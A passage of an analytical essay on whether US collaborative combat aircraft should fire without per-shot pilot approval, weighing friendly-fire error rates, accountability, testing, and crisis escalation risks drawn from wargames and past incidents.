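With the same 2 percent error rate, when the software fires, it is right 99.5 percent of the time in the first scenario and wrong two times out of three in the third. A commander could reasonably let it fire on its own in the opening days of a war with China and forbid it a month later, if by then most of the aircraft in the area were American. Someone would have to notice the change and issue the order, and they could easily neglect to do so when the software has a good record.

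These error rates are assumptions, and the real ones may be much lower. The example also assumes that errors are spread evenly, but they would probably come in clusters. If the software misidentifies one type of allied jet seen from behind, every CCA in the fleet will make the same mistake, perhaps on the same day.

### How many mistakes a pilot would catch

In the second row, the software proposes shots at 20 friendly aircraft and 800 enemies. If the pilot sees only an icon and the label "hostile", nothing on the screen distinguishes the 20 from the 800. A pilot who refused 5 percent of the shots out of unease would, on average, save one friendly aircraft and spare 40 enemies.

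Now suppose the pilot has separate information, such as the F-22's own radar, a call from a returning formation or the day's flight plan, and catches 15 of the 20 but still wrongly refuses 5 percent of the good shots. Approval then saves 15 friendly aircraft and spares 40 enemies. If more than 15 of those 40 each went on to shoot down a friendly aircraft, the force would lose more aircraft with pilot approval than without it.

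The best argument for Kendall's position on friendly fire is that enemy aircraft spared by the approval requirement can shoot down friendly pilots, and those losses matter as much as losses to friendly fire. Approval therefore seems most worth keeping when the radios work and many friendly aircraft are nearby, because separate information is most plentiful then. It seems least worth keeping in a crowded battle against a strong air force, where spared enemies are most dangerous.

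Real pilots may not use the information they have. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, found that a system's interface design contributes to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily, even in highly trained users such as pilots. The display could counter this by showing the evidence behind a label. For instance, it could show that the contact gave no IFF reply and that jamming has blocked every reply for the past two minutes, so the pilot would know that the missing reply means very little.

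### What it would take to prove the software better

Kendall would let machines choose targets once they do it better than people. In July 2026 he said the machine had to start out better than a person at their best, according to Military Times. Checking whether software meets that standard requires measuring the error rates of both the software and good pilots in the same situations.

Proving a low error rate takes many trials. If software makes no mistakes in n test encounters with friendly aircraft, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 2 percent would take 150 encounters without a mistake, and showing one below 0.1 percent would take 3,000. Flying 3,000 realistic encounters would be slow and expensive, so most would have to be simulated.

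A simulated enemy uses only the tactics that its programmers thought of. In war, the enemy will try new ones and look especially for those that make the software fire at its own side. The Sparrow missile did far worse in Vietnam than in peacetime tests, even though its targets there did nothing more unusual than turn hard. People also fall for new tricks, but a pilot who hears about one over the radio can be wary within minutes, whereas engineers have to change the software, test it and load it onto every aircraft.

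In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth about the revision of the Pentagon's directive, Senator Gallego raised the possibility that adversaries might deliberately trigger an incident. A friendly-fire incident, or one that killed civilians in an allied country, could lead that country to restrict American bases or overflight, which Gallego (2026) sees as a motive for adversaries to cause one. An enemy might, for example, jam IFF just as an ally's fighters were returning on a path that the software tends to classify as an attack. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat, how often it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how it would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations as well as by the weapons themselves.

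Only the last of those questions covers systems in which a person still approves every shot. It should cover them, because an enemy may be able to cause a friendly-fire strike by corrupting the recommendation that person relies on. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2025) predicts that after one such strike, coalition partners would demand an immediate halt to joint operations, which would amount to a strategic defeat in a war with a major power. In the Kuwaiti case, by contrast, CENTCOM's announcement of the loss thanked the Kuwaiti forces for their efforts, but there the host country had fired and the victims were American. A government whose own pilots had died because of American software would probably be less forgiving.

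Some opponents of machine decisions worry about ground combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement, so he authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but he opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians and much depends on reading people's intentions.

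Ramos grants that such weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, because the sky is predictable and has little clutter. An aircraft is easier to pick out against the sky than a rifleman in a ruined street, but working out whose aircraft it is can still be hard, as the crews of the Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries found. A pilot 60 km away can't read intentions from a face or a gesture, so the human strengths Ramos describes count for less in air combat. His essay is a good argument against copying CCA rules for ground robots, but a fairly weak one against CCAs.

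The Pentagon may not be able to do the necessary testing. In the Government Accountability Office's October 2026 survey, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in real operations, according to KJZZ. Testers are supposed to find risks, so it is more worrying that three officials didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system. Without monitoring, an error rate could rise from 2 to 10 percent and keep doing harm unnoticed.

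The auditors also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the same outlet that service members have to learn when not to hand a decision to a machine, which takes rigorous testing and training. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". For a CCA, those impacts would include shooting down American pilots, though his claim might be true of a planning tool.

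### Who answers for a wrong shot

Kendall thought in 2024 that the Air Force knew how to build the laws of war into its systems, and that the harder problem was whom to hold accountable when a weapon did something it shouldn't. He listed the person who used the weapon, its designer, its tester and somebody in the chain of command, but didn't choose among them. He told Breaking Defense that there had to be a discussion about how to hold them accountable.

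Responsibility is clearest when one person makes the decision. Ramos told his commander at once that the order to fire had been his. Responsibility was already less clear in the cases involving complicated machines. After the Tornado's loss in 2003, CENTCOM found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure. After the Gettysburg's mistake, the Navy removed the captain, though its investigators concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the shot. The vice admiral commanding the fleet wrote that he too had "failed to effectively assess the total risk". The Navy redacted most of its other disciplinary decisions.

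If a pilot tells a CCA to attack four particular aircraft and one of them is friendly, the pilot made the mistake, perhaps an understandable one. If a commander orders it to attack a class of aircraft and the software misidentifies one, the commander never chose that aircraft. But a commander who has read the test results knows the error rate. If that rate is 2 percent and the order covers 200 friendly aircraft, the commander can expect about four wrongful shots and accepts them by signing the order. If the real rate turns out to be 10 percent because the testers never tried heavy jamming, the commander is less to blame for the 16 additional wrongful shots, and the testers and whoever approved their work are more to blame.

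The Air Force could settle who is responsible for friendly fire before it fields the aircraft by requiring a named officer to accept the measured error rate and the conditions under which testers measured it. That officer would also have to withdraw permission to fire when those conditions no longer hold. Otherwise the F-22 pilot directing the CCA will probably be blamed as the nearest human operator, even if the link was down and the pilot could not have intervened.

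## Would removing human approval make escalation more likely?

Removing human approval would probably make escalation more likely in a crisis, when two armed air forces are flying close to each other but are not yet at war. If a CCA shot down a friendly jet by mistake, its own side would lose an aircraft and perhaps a crew, but the same mistake with a Chinese fighter in peacetime could kill the pilot and would give a Chinese commander a reason to fire back. Such a mistake would matter much less once the two countries were fighting openly.

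Direct evidence is scarce. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, examines the nuclear version of the question in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He concludes that it is too early for an empirical assessment and that there are logical arguments on either side. For uncrewed aircraft, the evidence comes from a few wargames and some real shootdowns.

### An accidental first shot

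Suppose a crisis has brought more patrols into the same airspace. A Chinese fighter turns towards a CCA and locks on with its radar, as pilots sometimes do to warn an intruder off. The CCA's software classifies this as the start of an attack and fires. A second Chinese fighter fires back in self-defence. Both governments hear about it minutes later, and each has to judge whether the other meant to shoot.

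A pilot who had to approve the shot might have recognized that it was a warning. But leaders can also stop escalation after the first death, and they often have. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the 24 Americans for 11 days, and the two governments settled the matter by letter. The Council on Foreign Relations (2013) cited the collision as a warning that people make more errors when fast weapons leave them little time. That supports caution in such encounters, but it doesn't obviously support keeping a person in the decision.

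A single error may be unlikely to start a war, but a long crisis offers many chances for one. If software wrongly fires in a fraction e of its encounters, the chance of at least one wrong shot in n encounters is:

P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With ten encounters a day for 100 days, and an average of one wrong shot per 1,000 encounters, the chance of at least one wrong shot is about 63 percent. A pilot who caught nine in ten of those mistakes, and made none of their own, would reduce that to about 10 percent. Better software could achieve the same reduction, but nobody can collect realistic data on how a Chinese pilot behaves in a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

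### Two programs reacting to each other

The other side's software may also react to the CCA's in ways that neither side's engineers intended. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre compared this danger to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon an automated program began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for an American investment fund. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another, at one point trading 27,000 in 14 seconds. The extra volume made the first program sell faster, which pushed prices down further. The Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes. The futures exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

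Each trading program followed its owner's instructions, and the crash came from their interaction. Scharre worries that opposing weapons could start a "flash war" in the same way, with no equivalent of an exchange to halt the fighting. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme trades, but no one could undo the damage from a flash war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the risks that researchers expect from military AI.

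This could happen quickly. Suppose two formations of four CCAs, each aircraft carrying four missiles, approach each other. Each side's software fires two missiles three seconds after each one fired at its formation. One CCA then fires by mistake.

| Seconds after the first shot | Missiles launched | By | Total launched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Side A | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Side B | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | Side A | 7 |
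| 9 | 8 | Side B | 15 |
| 12 | 11 (all it has left) | Side A | 26 |
| 15 | 6 (all it has left) | Side B | 32 |

A missile fired from 60 km needs about 51 seconds to arrive, so both sides would have fired everything before either had lost an aircraft. If side A's pilot stopped its CCAs after ten seconds, the two sides would fire 15 missiles in total instead of 32, because side B's software would have no more launches to respond to.

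Each air force tests its software against a guess about the other's, so competent engineers could write rules that combine like this without knowing it until the two systems meet. An enemy could also provoke the interaction by using a jammer to make a radar show missiles that aren't there. American prosecutors accused a British trader of adding to the flash crash in a similar way, with large numbers of fake orders.

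The comparison with the stock market is also weaker in other ways. A CCA runs out of missiles, whereas a program can keep trading as long as the market is open. Someone would have to order the fight extended to airbases or ships, unless software also controls the weapons used against them. An air force can also install its own version of the five-second halt without anyone else's consent, for instance by having each CCA stop after firing one missile until a person confirms that the fight should continue. That would be a serious handicap in a large war but a minor one in a crisis.

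Fast software could also make it harder to end a war. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes how Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. It warns that leaders might lose control of escalation and struggle to stop the fighting. If two governments agree to a ceasefire at noon, a CCA that has lost its link won't receive the news. It could break the ceasefire until 12:30 if its order expires after half an hour, or until 6 p.m. if the order lasts six hours.

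### Expecting to win by striking first

Leaders could also start a war deliberately because they fear losing one quickly. Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* is the best-known treatment of speed and stability. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the subject, says he analysed how autonomous weapons could speed up operations and reduce human control over battlefield choices. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine speed can bring faster victory or faster defeat, and that fear of a fast defeat could lead nuclear-armed countries to automate their first-strike forces.

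In his 2026 article he adds that such a country might plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or give lower commanders authority to launch them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) also links autonomous weapons to instability in a crisis, meaning strong incentives to attack quickly.

Whether speed creates such an incentive depends on whether it helps the side that attacks first more than the side that is defending. Suppose a government values peace at 100, winning a war at 80 and losing it at 0. It has a chance w₁ of winning if it strikes first and w₂ if the other side does. It does better by striking first once the probability of an enemy attack, q, exceeds:

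q = (100 − 80w₁) / (100 − 80w₂)

| Effect of faster software | Chance of winning after striking first | Chance of winning after being struck | Striking first pays when q exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Helps the attacker | 85% | 15% | 36% |
| Helps the defender | 55% | 45% | 88% |

Letting CCAs fire without approval probably has a small effect on the chance of escalation. The main advantage of a surprise attack in the Pacific would come from missiles that hit airbases while aircraft are still on the ground, and the rules for a CCA's own missiles don't change that. At long range, a ten-second wait for approval delays the CCA's missile by only five or six seconds. Horowitz also notes that nuclear powers already plan for rapid conventional defeat, so a faster air war need not undermine nuclear deterrence. Leaders who overrate the technology may still fear losing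 quickly, and public claims that the slower side will lose encourage that fear.

### When the lost aircraft has no crew

Some evidence points the other way. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whose airspace it had been in. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident had many of the conditions for a wider war but didn't become one because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets, then called them off, saying they would have killed an estimated 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

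The drone cost $130 million, but Trump gave more weight to the absence of casualties. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a person aboard would have made a big difference. An Iranian commander said his forces had also seen a crewed American patrol plane nearby and chosen not to shoot at it. If that is true, both sides treated the loss of an uncrewed aircraft as less serious than the loss of a crewed one.

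Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this idea with wargames in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to propose a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

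All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. Only teams that lost a crew talked about punishing Katunia. The drone teams suggested diplomatic protests, flights further from the border, fighter escorts or a show of force. All four worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation, though two of the crewed teams did too.

Seven games are too few for statistical conclusions, and nobody played Katunia, so the teams never faced a response. Lin-Greenberg checked the results with a survey experiment on military officers. He also compares two similar real incidents. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

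This is good evidence that losing a CCA would be less likely to start a war than losing an F-22 and its pilot. But it concerns aircraft being shot down, and removing human approval changes what the CCA itself shoots at. If a CCA kills a Chinese pilot, Chinese leaders are in the position of the teams that lost the MC-12, and their loss is no smaller because the CCA had nobody aboard.

The calming effect also depends on whether the target has a crew. A CCA that wrongly shoots down a Chinese drone would probably cause a protest, so an air force could let CCAs fire without approval at missiles and uncrewed aircraft during a crisis, and still require a person to approve shots at crewed aircraft. The software would then have to tell crewed fighters from uncrewed ones at long range, which will get harder as drones grow to the size of fighters.

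Restraint after a loss may also encourage more attacks. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk on his later work, Lin-Greenberg thinks drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations, which become more frequent but usually milder. He warned in the 2022 paper that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response.

### A wargame with machines on both sides

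RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a wargame set in a future East Asia that pitted China against the United States and its allies, including Japan. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published a move-by-move account of the game.

In the wargame, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China watched, then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When that failed, China turned to submarines and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down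 uncrewed ones. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but that is hard to see in the events the foundation describes. The blockade escalated the conflict because the Americans couldn't tell what it was meant to achieve. The submarine campaign probably looked low-risk to China because its first targets had no crews, but each attack on a machine brought the two sides closer to attacking people. The allies, who relied more on human decisions, sank the crewed submarine because they had decided China's behaviour was unacceptable.

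Based on the game, RAND judged that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting at the front, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people do the fighting. Japan and the United States followed the safer pattern, but they lost the initiative to China, which chose when to escalate. This was a single exploratory game, and different players might have got a different result.

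RAND's players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Later experimental work gives some reason to think this could succeed. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to intervene. Some read an ambiguous threat, and others read an explicit nuclear threat that either people or an automated system would carry out. The study found some evidence, though inconsistent, that the automated threat was more credible or more effective than the one people would carry out.

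The logic is that a machine will carry out a threat when a person might hesitate. A government could likewise try to deter a rival by announcing that its CCAs would fire on any aircraft that crossed a certain line. But people may react differently to the threat of a dogfight than to a nuclear threat. The rival would also have to take the announcement on trust. If it wrongly assumed the threat was a bluff and crossed the line, the CCAs would start the fight that the announcement was meant to prevent.

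### One encounter under different rules

Suppose an F-22 pilot is patrolling near the Senkaku Islands during a crisis, with two CCAs 20 km ahead. A crewed Chinese J-20 flies towards one of them and locks its radar on it from 60 km away. The two aircraft are closing at 500 metres per second, so they will meet in two minutes. A missile from either would arrive in a little under a minute.

Under per-shot approval, the CCA reports the J-20's lock, and the pilot decides whether it may fire. The pilot knows that J-20s have locked on like this every day this week, so he or she refuses and turns the CCA away. The pilot can also call the J-20 on an international radio frequency. If the J-20 fires, the pilot still has time to approve a shot back. If jamming has cut the link, the CCA doesn't fire, and at worst the United States loses an uncrewed aircraft.

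Under supervision, the CCA announces that it will fire in five seconds unless the pilot objects. A pilot who is busy with the other CCA may miss the message. Once the missile is in the air, cutting off its updates won't stop it. The pilot can still stop the next shot and radio the J-20 that the launch was a mistake, which would give the J-20 most of a minute to turn and run. If the link is jammed, nobody receives the announcement and the CCA fires.

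Under prior authorization, the risk of escalation depends on the orders the commander wrote before take-off. A strict order might require the CCA to turn away from a radar lock and fire only at an aircraft that has launched a missile at it. A loose one might allow it to fire at any Chinese fighter that locks on to it within 80 km.

| Arrangement | Last chance to prevent the first shot | If the link is already jammed |
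| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-shot approval | The pilot's answer | The CCA holds fire |
| Supervision | The five seconds after the announcement | The CCA fires |
| Prior authorization, strict order | Writing the order, or cancelling it by radio | The CCA turns away |
| Prior authorization, loose order | Writing the order, or cancelling it by radio | The CCA fires |

The strict order is safer here than supervision, even though nobody is watching the CCA. Its safety depends on the CCA detecting missile launches correctly, since a false detection would cause the same accidental shot. In every version, people on both sides would still decide whether to send more aircraft after the first exchange. They would have better information if the CCA had recorded what it detected and the record showed that the shot was an error.

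### Strict in a crisis, loose in a war

Supporters of delegation can reply that military weakness also causes wars. If Chinese leaders believe that American CCAs will lose because the aircraft have to wait for approval, China has more reason to attack. If a CCA always turns away from a radar lock, Chinese pilots also learn that they can push it out of any airspace. RAND's game supports this reply, because the allies lost the initiative by being cautious.

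Software can store several sets of rules, so an air force could use strict ones in a crisis and looser ones in open war. This would reduce the danger of an accidental first shot during a crisis, when it matters most, while China would still have to expect aircraft operating under the faster, looser rules in a war.

The strict rules would be hard to loosen just as a war starts. An attacker who strikes first would face CCAs still under those rules, and jamming may stop the order to loosen them from reaching CCAs already in the air. Commanders could program the CCAs to switch by themselves if they detect, say, ten missile launches within a minute. But then software would determine whether a war had begun, and false signals from an enemy or a fault could trigger the switch. It would be safer to leave that decision to a person and accept that the CCAs already airborne might do badly in the first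 minutes, a much smaller disadvantage than fighting the whole war under per-shot approval.

### Agreements about encounters

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem at sea. Their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on it, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. In spring 2026 he wrote that the new agreement could build on the talks the United States and China were already holding about incidents at sea.

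Existing commitments don't settle the patrol scenario. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons, but that agreement doesn't cover a CCA's missiles. Sixty countries have endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Its norms are general and don't prescribe what an uncrewed jet should do when a fighter's radar locks onto it.

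A forum of the kind Horowitz proposes could address that question. Each side could tell the other how its uncrewed aircraft will respond to a radar lock and at what distance they will treat an approach as hostile. Each could then check whether the other's aircraft behaved as described. Disclosure would make accidental shots less likely, but Chinese pilots would also learn exactly how close they could come to a CCA without drawing fire.
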